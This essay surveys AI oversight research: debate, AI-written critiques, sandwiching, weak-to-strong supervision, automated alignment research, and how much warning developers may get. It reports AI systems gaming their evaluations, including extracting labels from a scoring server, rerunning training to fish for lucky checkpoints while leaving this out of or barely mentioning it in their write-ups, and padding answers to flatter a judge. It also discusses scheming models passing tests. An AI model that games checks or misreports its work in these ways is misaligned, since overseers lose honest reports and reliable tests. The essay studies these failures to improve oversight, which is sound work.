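Both men helped to invent debate as an oversight method and know the field well. But they run alignment organisations, and Resolution wants to raise $100–150 million, so Irving has a reason to stress urgency.

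Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, argued for a timeline of about ten years, because AI would need a lot of data to learn long, fuzzy tasks such as running a company or an election campaign, and companies can collect it only gradually as people use their models. This argument is reasonable, because a project that takes a year gives feedback on the final result only once a year. Irving agreed that it could take ten years and hoped that it would. But he replied that AI is quickly getting better at turning existing records into training tasks, and that companies have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on data.

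Even if Reed is right about superintelligence, developers may need better oversight well before it arrives. An AI that can't run a company may still write code that no human reviewer can follow. Ten years is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate of the time available for oversight research than as a central one.

These forecasts are also about when the harm could come, not how much warning there will be. The warning starts when the signs become clear, so it will be shorter than the forecast time unless they are clear already, as they are for AI-written mathematics without formal proof.

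### Why the warning may be short or absent

Ratings can keep improving while the model gets worse, as the Atari agents showed. Kenton and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a language model without debate, using a weaker AI model as the judge. They could see the decline only because they had the correct answers to the maths problems. A developer without those answers would have seen only the rising scores and had no reason to stop training.

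Irving gives a similar example from the board game Go. A program that trains against one opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work only on that opponent. It wins more and more games while becoming a bad player, and nobody finds out until it plays a stronger opponent. Human raters also have roughly fixed ability, and there may be no stronger judge available once the model is better than the best experts.

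A model that behaves well on familiar tasks can also behave badly on new ones. Around 2022, Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. The team noticed because anyone can recognise a racist poem, but they might never have noticed a similar failure on a task that people couldn't judge. Irving fears that something like this could happen suddenly, on many tasks, as models pass human ability.

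Christiano doubts that developers assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Companies could improve their chances of noticing by running the rater tests on every new model and tracking the trend. Suppose raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones by 70 percentage points for one model, 55 for the next and 40 for the one after. If that trend continues, the gap will disappear in fewer than three more releases. With a release every four months, the company would have about 11 months' warning.

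Nobody can run these tests on hard fuzzy tasks, so the developer may have only as much time to build a method as it can get by arranging a delay. Almost any method would therefore have to be ready in advance.

### What a slowdown would add

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the most concrete recent proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei opposes a general pause.

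Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait for every new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. The waits don't add up in full because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates use the same forecasting model, from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland's figure also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

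Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He imagines six more generations of models, which at 14 days each would add 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day wait would add only 37 days.

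These delays are far shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and shorter still compared with debate's eight years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

A short pause could still help a protocol that is nearly ready. Irving would use a pause of at least a few months to move people and computing power from capabilities to safety. He says companies could then use training methods two to ten times slower, which they would never accept in a race. Anthropic's 14-day rule also lets the company use the new model for safety research during the wait.

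How long a pause can last depends partly on security. Christiano worries that if a company builds a very powerful model and then holds it back, somebody may steal it or the techniques behind it. Spending on model security could therefore also give researchers more time to develop oversight methods.

### One, three and ten years of warning

The table shows how long before the warning the work must start, assuming a delay of four months (0.3 years). Debate had six years of development, from 2018 to 2024, and two years of training tests. Adding a guess of one year for integration makes nine years in total. The middle column halves each stage, in case a larger team could work twice as fast. For AI-written critiques, the table counts two years of research plus the same guess for integration.

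| Warning | Time available | Debate at its past pace (9 years) | Debate at twice that pace (4.5 years) | AI-written critiques (3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 years | 7.7 years before | 3.2 years before | 1.7 years before |
| 3 years | 3.3 years | 5.7 years before | 1.2 years before | No head start needed |
| 10 years | 10.3 years | No head start needed | No head start needed | No head start needed |

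With one year of warning, a developer has time to integrate a method and perhaps repeat the most important tests on its newest model. Development and the main training tests must be complete before that year begins, even for a fairly simple method like AI-written critiques. If Christiano's one-year scenario comes true, a protocol started today won't be ready unless AI makes the research much faster. A funder mainly worried about that scenario should pay for integrating existing methods or for efforts to gain more time.

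Three years of warning would give a developer just enough time for training tests and integration at debate's past pace. The developer would need to start with a finished design, including an answer to any known way of defeating it. Debate doesn't quite meet that standard, because obfuscated arguments remain a problem, but it's close enough that more work now could plausibly make it ready in time on Irving's timeline. A new method started in December 2026 would be ready in late 2035 at debate's pace, or in mid-2031 at twice that pace.

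With ten years of warning, there is time to complete every stage after the warning arrives. At debate's past pace, though, only 1.3 years would be left over, and another theoretical problem like the one that took five years to work around would take longer than that. At twice that pace, a funder could wait more than five years after the warning before starting.

Expecting ten years of warning would be a good reason to put the money elsewhere for now. But someone who expects superintelligence in ten years, with clear signs of failure only in the last year, should plan for one year of warning. They would also have nine years to prepare before those signs appear, which is enough even at the pace debate has developed so far.

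## Deciding whether AI researchers could invent the methods later

The estimate of nine years for debate assumes that people do the work. If AI systems soon do most alignment research, they might need only weeks for the same work, and anything people finish before then will be a small part of the total. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports the common argument that most relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", just before AI becomes extremely powerful, so most work done now is marginal.

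Critics who raise this objection agree that raters will fall behind and that developers will urgently need better methods. They dispute only that people have to invent those methods in advance, which makes the objection hard to answer with the insurance argument.

### Leike's plan for automated alignment research

Automated alignment research is alignment research that AI systems mostly do themselves. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike proposes doing it in three steps. Developers first build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They then check its work, which human experts can still read because the model is at human level. Finally, the model works out how to align superintelligence. Leike expects the last step to succeed if the problem is solvable at all, because a model as good as people at alignment research can figure out whatever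 they could have.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives a further reason to prefer this route. A trustworthy AI researcher should be no harder to build than a trustworthy superintelligence. So if people could build a trustworthy superintelligence on their own, they could also build the researcher first and then work faster with its help. The route might even work where people alone would fail. Carlsmith also worries that without it, if AI greatly speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on a small number of slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time.

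In January 2026, Leike thought such a model was close. Claude was writing almost all of the research code, and Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 had passed the Anthropic alignment team's interview for brainstorming research ideas. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

One problem is that alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, and Anthropic had made little progress on such tasks. Leike replies that developers can still score much of it. They can measure progress on scalable oversight with performance gap recovered (PGR), the score for weak-to-strong supervision, and use automated auditing to measure how well a finished model behaves. In other areas, they could write a scoring guide and refine it until it is hard to cheat. An AI with poor taste in research ideas can try a great many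 of them, and people can have it replicate the best results several times.

If PGR accurately measures progress on oversight, little of the case for preparing remains. A developer could have thousands of AI researchers work on raising the score, and a human head start of a few years would hardly matter.

### Why judging the research is an oversight problem

One objection to leaving the invention of oversight methods to AI is that it is circular. Suppose an AI designs a new oversight protocol and reports that it works. People have to decide whether the report is right before they rely on the protocol. If they can't judge the report well alone, they need a reliable way to judge AI work that is too hard for them, which is what the protocol was supposed to provide.

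How well people can check an AI researcher's work depends on what the AI claims. Anyone with the data can check a claim that a protocol raises the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 0.3 to 0.6 on a particular set of questions. But a developer needs to know whether the protocol will keep judgements accurate on questions whose answers nobody knows. PGR can't be used to show this, because calculating it requires a strong model trained on correct labels, which hard, fuzzy tasks don't have. Somebody still has to judge, without a score to rely on, how closely the measurable tasks resemble the important ones.

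Anthropic's researchers classify the work differently. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives scalable oversight as an example of a hard-to-supervise task and contrasts it with problems that public benchmarks can measure. This view and Leike's can both be right, because raising the PGR on a fixed dataset is easy to score, but it is hard to find out whether the result means anything for superhuman models.

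The problem isn't completely circular, though. Under Leike's plan, people only need to judge research at about human level, and Carlsmith thinks AI could help them do this much more easily than it could help them judge superhuman research. The first AI researchers could then improve the methods for judging the next ones. But this only works if people can judge the first ones well enough, so some oversight has to be in place before the process starts.

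### Errors that survive review

The most detailed case against the plan is *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026 by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They assume that the AI researchers aren't scheming (covertly pursuing some goal of their own), but worry that even honest AI researchers could convince everyone that a dangerous model is safe.

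In their sketch of the plan, people and one generation of AI study the next generation. Before releasing the new model, they combine their research into an estimate of the probability that it isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the new model joins the team that assesses its successor. The plan fails if the estimate is high but the model is scheming.

A judgement about whether a model is aligned could easily be wrong, because nobody can safely measure alignment directly. Measuring it directly would mean putting a possibly dangerous model where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. They then have to judge what the results imply about the real model, and human judgement on such questions is unreliable.

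Other sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers can't count on the same correction, because a developer may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

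Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to spot in AI research. If developers train the AI on reviewers' approval, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. There will also be far more research to check, and some of it may rely on concepts that people can't understand.

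A separate danger is that copies of the same model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots, so ten papers they write can all be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a model passes ten tests, each of which a non-scheming model always passes and a scheming model passes 20% of the time. If a developer initially thinks scheming is as likely as not and treats the tests as independent, they will now put the chance of scheming at about one in ten million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any scheming model pass, the chance of scheming is about 9%, and further tests with the same flaw would barely lower it.

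Each of the ten papers could be correct about its own test, so reviewing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Developers could ask an AI to pick out the few papers that matter most, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but they would then be relying on the AI's judgement about which papers matter.

A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* similarly argues that people's trust in science depends more on different groups making different mistakes and criticising one another than on the good judgement of individual scientists. Those differences and that criticism would largely disappear if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research. The commenter adds that even simple tasks involve fuzzy judgements, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention, so nobody could separate them out and check them all.

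Existing oversight protocols don't solve this. Debate and amplification break a hard question into easier ones, but some of those will still be judgement calls on which experts disagree. Most protocols also assume that the answers are easy to combine, as they are in a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. Bowkis and colleagues say existing protocols can't do this satisfactorily. This counts against the insurance argument as well as Leike's view, because a developer could have debate ready in time and still lack a way to judge the assessment that matters most.

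Bowkis and colleagues show how automated research could fail, but they don't estimate how likely failure is. Using models from several companies should make the errors less correlated, although those models will have learned from much of the same data. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Irving, who wrote the paper with Bowkis and two others, helped to invent debate, and Leike works for a company that wants its AI to do more research.

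### Judging the researcher as well as the research

Carlsmith separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its claims, which is judging the output. Someone who can't follow string theory can consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how the publisher had it reviewed, which is judging the process. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one that good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be poor evidence, because it could easily invent one.

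This distinction exposes a weakness in the second step of Leike's plan. Alignment researchers who review a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, so they mainly need to catch honest mistakes. They have less reason to think this about an AI that was rewarded in training for convincing reviewers, so they may have to check its paper much more carefully than a human's paper of the same apparent quality.

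Developers can judge the process behind AI research in two main ways. The first is to study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't. For example, they could train a model on easy physics problems, see how well it does on medium ones, and use that to predict how it will do on problems too hard for them to grade. The second is to look inside the model for signs that it is trying to deceive them. A scheming model could defeat the first method by behaving well wherever it expects people to check.

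Bowkis and colleagues think the behavioural method has a problem even if the AI isn't scheming. To confirm that good work on gradable tasks carries over to the others, a developer must either grade the others, which is the original problem, or understand generalisation well enough to predict it, which would itself take a lot of research.

Carlsmith is more hopeful because some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest. Scientists who use experiments and mathematics have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad, even when there is no single number to improve. Philosophers and futurists have a much weaker record because they mostly rely on thinking about the question. Carlsmith groups a lot of alignment research with the experimental sciences. AI could do a huge amount of that work first, including experiments on oversight, and the results would help people judge the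 more conceptual work later.

This is the best answer to the circularity objection, because people start with research they can already judge and work up from there. But mistakes along the way are more serious in alignment than in most fields. A company whose capabilities researchers are fooled by a bad result loses a training run and can try again, but it may not get another chance if it is fooled by a bad safety assessment.

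### What AI researchers have managed so far

Anthropic used weak-to-strong supervision to test the easiest part of the plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the PGR when a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Each copy had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and all nine shared their findings on a forum. The copies didn't have the correct labels, so they sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR.

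Two human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI researchers reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked about 112 hours in total, and they were tuning existing methods rather than looking for new ones. The AI researchers could also submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect practising on the test. One trick was to change a single prediction and work out the correct label from whether the score rose. On a maths task, an AI researcher noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the weak supervisor. None of the human researchers had predicted these hacks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says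 the team detected and disqualified such entries.

The results on new data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. Another method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then took one idea that had scored 0.78 on the small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect the idea didn't work because they had drawn out the model's own preferences too crudely. They report no production test of the method that scored 0.97.

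In an August follow-up that came closer to production, Chen and colleagues set AI researchers to work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and all ten methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced human researchers had also proposed ideas, and the AI researchers passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI researchers could try well over a hundred methods per failure.

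The same team then had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap using about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. However, the score came from the kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was working to improve, and Chen and colleagues say their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

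Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder test in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to run experiments.

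GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a more generous assessment, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come from earlier work Sol already knew. The full report, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), gives Claude Fable 5 only 2%, which is treated as no improvement in the shorter account. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's reruns are described in its records as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

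Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still didn't match it, so having the idea wasn't the only difficulty. The test covered one technique and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye stress that AI is improving exceptionally fast at such work, so a repeat in a year could have very different results.

Anthropic and Epoch AI both gave their models a score to improve, so the large difference in their results probably has more to do with the human benchmarks. Anthropic's models had to beat a week of tuning by two people, while Epoch's had to match a successful published invention. An experiment by Prime Intellect, an AI company, also suggests that today's models are better at refining methods than at inventing them. On a task to train a small language model in fewer steps, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, but no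 run by any model produced a fundamentally new method.

### Whether early work adds or multiplies

How much today's research will matter depends on how it combines with the AI research that comes later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple possibilities:

additive: progress = human work + AI work

multiplicative: progress = human understanding × AI work

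Suppose people contribute 10 units of work before crunch time and AI then contributes 990. On the additive view, doubling the early human work raises the total from 1,000 to 1,010, a gain of 1%, so a funder might as well wait. On the multiplicative view, people direct and judge the AI's research, and doubling what they understand doubles what they get from it, so early work becomes more valuable as AI improves.

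The experiments give some support to each view. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the AI chose its own direction, and found no clear difference. This suggests that individual human ideas add little on tasks that can be scored well. But when the team removed the AI's review of earlier research on sycophancy, the share of the gap it closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was a single run, but it suggests that AI researchers do build on published human research. Wen and colleagues found that giving each AI researcher a different vague direction led to faster progress and a higher final score, because otherwise they all soon settled on similar ideas. In both experiments, the AI also depended on people to choose the problem and build the tests.

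People also disagree about what kind of human understanding will be scarce. A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* doubts that AI will need expert human supervisors on particular topics for long, and expects poor oversight to be the more lasting limit because developers won't be able to use their strongest models safely. Another participant objects that nobody can scientifically estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can show that better oversight makes a stronger model safe enough to use. That is a fair criticism of precise risk figures, but developers still have to decide which models to use, and more accurate judgements of the models' work would help.

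A model with a bottleneck may be more realistic than either formula. Suppose AI researchers propose 100 oversight protocols a month and people can reliably judge five. With ten times as many AI researchers, there will be 1,000 proposals a month, but people will still judge only five. A better test that halves the time per judgement would raise that to ten. In that case, early work on testing protocols would help more than early work on inventing them, because AI will soon propose far more protocols than people can judge, and better tests would let people use more of them.

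### What can wait and what must come first

AI researchers could greatly shorten the lead time for debate. The nine-year estimate consists of six years of development, two of training tests and one of integration. If AI makes only the training tests ten times faster, the total is still 7.2 years. If it also makes development ten times faster, the total falls to 1.8 years, and cutting integration to three months would bring it to about one year. A developer with one year of warning and a four-month delay would then need no head start on debate itself. But about two-thirds of the eight-year saving comes from development, where people have to decide whether a design is sound, and the whole saving depends on having capable AI researchers when the warning arrives.

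**Work with a clear score can mostly wait.** This includes trying variants of a protocol, tuning its settings and writing the code to run it. Google DeepMind's team had to find a word limit and a learning rate that kept debate training stable, and AI could probably run that kind of search. Developers would have to repeat much of the tuning on each new model anyway. AI can also increasingly prove precisely stated theorems about a protocol, and a machine can check the proofs. Someone still has to decide whether a theorem's assumptions hold for real debaters and judges.

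The tests need to come first, because a developer can't find out whether a protocol helps people judge research without research tasks that have known answers and that the AI hasn't seen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects finished after the AI's training data ends, or questions that are easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else. People have to collect and carefully check these tasks, and they should withhold some from the AI researchers, which may learn to exploit any test they can use repeatedly.

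Developers also need to know how good their researchers are at catching mistakes in AI research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers flawed research without telling them it is flawed, and seeing what they find. If they miss fairly simple flaws, they will probably miss subtle ones. The proposal's author doubts that the current design works, so somebody would have to improve it first. If reviewers miss half the flaws, it would be much better for a company to learn this before it starts relying on them.

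Before AI does most of the research, developers will also need at least one protocol that works on research at about human level, and a way to combine evidence whose errors may be correlated. The protocol doesn't have to work on a superintelligence, so AI-written critiques might be enough for the first AI researchers if people can confirm the flaws they point out. Combining correlated evidence is further from being solved, and an AI can't be trusted to solve it alone, because checking its answer would require knowing how to combine such evidence.

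Some conceptual work also has to start early because AI may not speed it up much. A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* would prioritize problems that AI could help solve faster once people had worked on them for a few years. Obfuscated arguments may be such a problem. If people can state exactly what a solution would have to achieve, AI researchers could search for one and a machine could check the proof. Funders should therefore usually prefer work on stating precisely what debate has to guarantee over work on a new variant of debate.

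## Testing methods on stand-ins for future overseers

Evidence on whether a method will still work on stronger models comes largely from stand-in tests. Researchers make the overseer weaker than the AI in a controlled way, then compare the overseer's verdicts with known answers. How much such a test can show depends on which features of future oversight it imitates.

### Non-experts checked by experts

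Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed an experimental design called sandwiching in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which the AI is better than the non-experts overseeing it but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and experts grade the result only once the non-experts think they have succeeded. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, which doctors would then grade.

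Anthropic ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
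| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people closed 55% of the gap between themselves and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. These results come from only eight people. The team dropped the best participant from each group of five because both outperformed the model on their own, so they weren't weaker overseers. It also told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody will be able to do for a future overseer. Even at the highest confidence the scale allowed, the participants' combined vote was wrong on 19% of exam questions.

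Sandwiching is a good imitation of relying on an assistant that knows more than you do, but this experiment put no pressure on the assistant to deceive. The model's mistakes came from ignorance or bad reasoning, and nobody had trained it to win these participants' approval. Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the AI, and for some kinds of work there may soon be none.

### Judges who can't see the text

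Another way to weaken an overseer is to hide information from it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Two copies of a model with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model arguing for an answer that is wrong half the time.

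Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having each write several arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. So on these questions, skilled debaters found it easier to argue for the truth than against it.

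Consultancy is a weak comparison, though. A judge who believed everything the consultant said would score 50%. The debate researcher Julian Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in an earlier experiment had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. His team therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Judges still became more accurate as the debaters improved, but not under consultancy.

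Hiding a text from the judge simulates the position of an overseer who lacks facts that the AI can point to. Once a debater quotes the decisive sentence, the judge can usually see why it matters. A future overseer may instead have every page of a proof but be unable to follow it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future AI may have advantages over its overseers besides knowing more facts.

### Small models judging large ones

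Researchers use a smaller model as the judge to imitate an overseer who sees everything but understands less. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this on nine tasks, including maths, logic and science questions, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It also clearly beat the judge working alone on tasks with a text hidden from the judge, but had little or no advantage on the other tasks. Much of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments therefore probably came from passing on evidence rather than from helping the judge reason.

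Small models are popular judges because they are cheap and fast. One study used about five million model calls, and collecting that many judgements from people would be impossible. But people and models respond differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about little-known scientific and technological developments. The experiments used 507 human judgements, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

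The human result is encouraging but modest, since random guessing would score 50%. The AI result is limited because the judges already got 85% right before the debate started. They aren't very weak overseers on these questions, and debate has less room to help them.

Pooling several people's verdicts seems to help. In the same study, a vote weighted by confidence raised human accuracy after a debate from 45.8% to 65.3%. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, a similar vote raised accuracy on the story questions from 76.8% to 86.0%. In the 2026 study, no method tested for combining AI judges' verdicts significantly improved accuracy, perhaps because models tend to make the same mistakes.

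*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found a difference between two AI judges. GPT-4o did better with a strong consultant than with a weak one, but the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B was swayed equally by both. An experiment with a judge like Qwen can't show whether people would notice that their consultant was weak. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) likewise say that their simulations, in which one model checks another, don't measure how reliably people check.

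### Small models as teachers

In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model supplies the labels used to train a stronger one. Burns and colleagues tried it in 2023 on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the stronger model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on the language tasks. It usually recovered only about 10% on ChatGPT preferences, which is worrying because reward models are trained to predict preferences.

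The researchers improved some of these results on the language tasks by changing the training to reward the strong model for confidence in its own answers when they differed from its supervisor's. For the widest gap, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. No technique worked on every task. When the gap was wide, the strong model often improved at first and then got worse as it learned to copy its supervisor's mistakes. The researchers could find the best point to stop training only because they had the correct labels.

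This design imitates a rater whose labels are often wrong, but it uses a small model's errors in place of human ones. Another problem is that GPT-4, the strong model, had already read a great deal of human writing relevant to these tasks, so the labels mostly had to draw out abilities that people had already demonstrated. Superhuman knowledge won't be in anyone's writing and may be harder to draw out.

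The usual score for these tests, performance gap recovered (PGR), depends heavily on which result is used as the bottom of the gap, or floor. Burns and colleagues, and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), use the weak supervisor's own score. In Google DeepMind's 2026 debate training, Kenton and colleagues instead used the score of the model after training with an AI judge alone. The model's highest score on maths problems was 72.63% with the judge alone, 74.74% with debate, and 77.30% with correct answers, so the PGR for debate is (74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63), or 0.45.

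The judge solved 66.70% of the problems on its own. With that as the floor, debate's PGR would be 0.76, and training without debate would score 0.56. Neither choice of floor is wrong, but a reader who compares PGRs from two studies without checking the floors can easily be misled. It also helps to check the raw scores, since a PGR of 0.45 here means about two more correct answers in every hundred.

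### Debate as a source of training labels

The most useful recent evidence on when debate helps comes from Elasky and colleagues, who in May 2026 tested it as a way to label a stronger model's work. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then marked the solution right or wrong. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic's only advantage over the judge was greater ability. In the comparison condition, the first copy defended its solution and there was no critic.

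The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages one score for right solutions and one for wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows the share of problems each model could solve alone and how much debate changed the judge's score.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
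| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (may be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (may be chance) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and failed in the two pairs where the critic was no better. The gap in their solving ability doesn't predict where debate helps. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost the same gap, about nine points, but debate greatly helped only the Qwen judge.

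Those two judges also did less checking of their own when there was a critic. Among correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had verified the solution itself in 82% of cases without a critic and 31% with one, and the Qwen3-4B judge in 67% and 53%. The judges that benefited from debate kept checking in at least 91% of cases. The weaker ones apparently tended to summarise what the critic said rather than check it.

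Where debate helped, the gain came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. False approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right solutions as before. For training, reducing false approvals is more valuable than reducing false rejections, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to give more like it.

The size of the benefit is less certain. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. When the researchers replaced the judge with the 122B model, the gain fell to 3.3, because the new judge needed less help. Five pairs of models are also too few to establish a general rule.

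If the rule holds, it should become easier to find a critic who is better than the judge, because critics will keep improving and people's unaided judgement won't. But the judge also has to keep checking the critic's points, which will be harder when they are difficult to follow. A developer can test for both conditions before relying on the protocol by measuring the critic and the judge separately on problems with known answers and reading a sample of the judge's reasoning.

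A commenter on *when does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the study, objected that the study's format isn't really debate, because the critic is free to agree with the solution. The researchers accepted that the format isn't adversarial. The study is therefore better evidence for AI-written critiques than for debate between opponents each trying to win.

### When the model trains against the judge

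Most of these experiments use models that have had no chance to learn what fools their judge, whereas real training gives a model thousands of chances. *debate with self play best of n optimization* describes an approximation of training that takes little compute, in which a model writes several answers or arguments and the experimenters keep the one that does best with the judge. According to the post, success on this test is necessary but not sufficient, because actual training can find tricks that the model would almost never produce by chance.

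Kenton and colleagues actually trained a model in their 2026 experiment. When it was trained without debate, the model learned to add remarks to its solutions that were written to look like the judge's own. About 90% of its answers did this after 30% of the training, and nearly all did after 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A test at the start of training would have found almost none of this.

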